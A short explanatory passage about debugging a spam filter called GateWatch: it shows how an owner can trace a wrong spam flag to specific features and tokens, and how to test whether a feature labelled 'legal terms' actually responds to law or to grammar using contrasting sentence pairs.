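The exact rule is still useful for finding errors. If GateWatch wrongly flags a message as spam, its owner can see which of the few values led to the decision and which tokens activated those features. To check the label "legal terms" in the grammar circuit, the owner could write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention the law, and others that differ only in whether they are grammatical. If the feature responds to the grammar and not to the law, the circuit may be sound and the label wrong.
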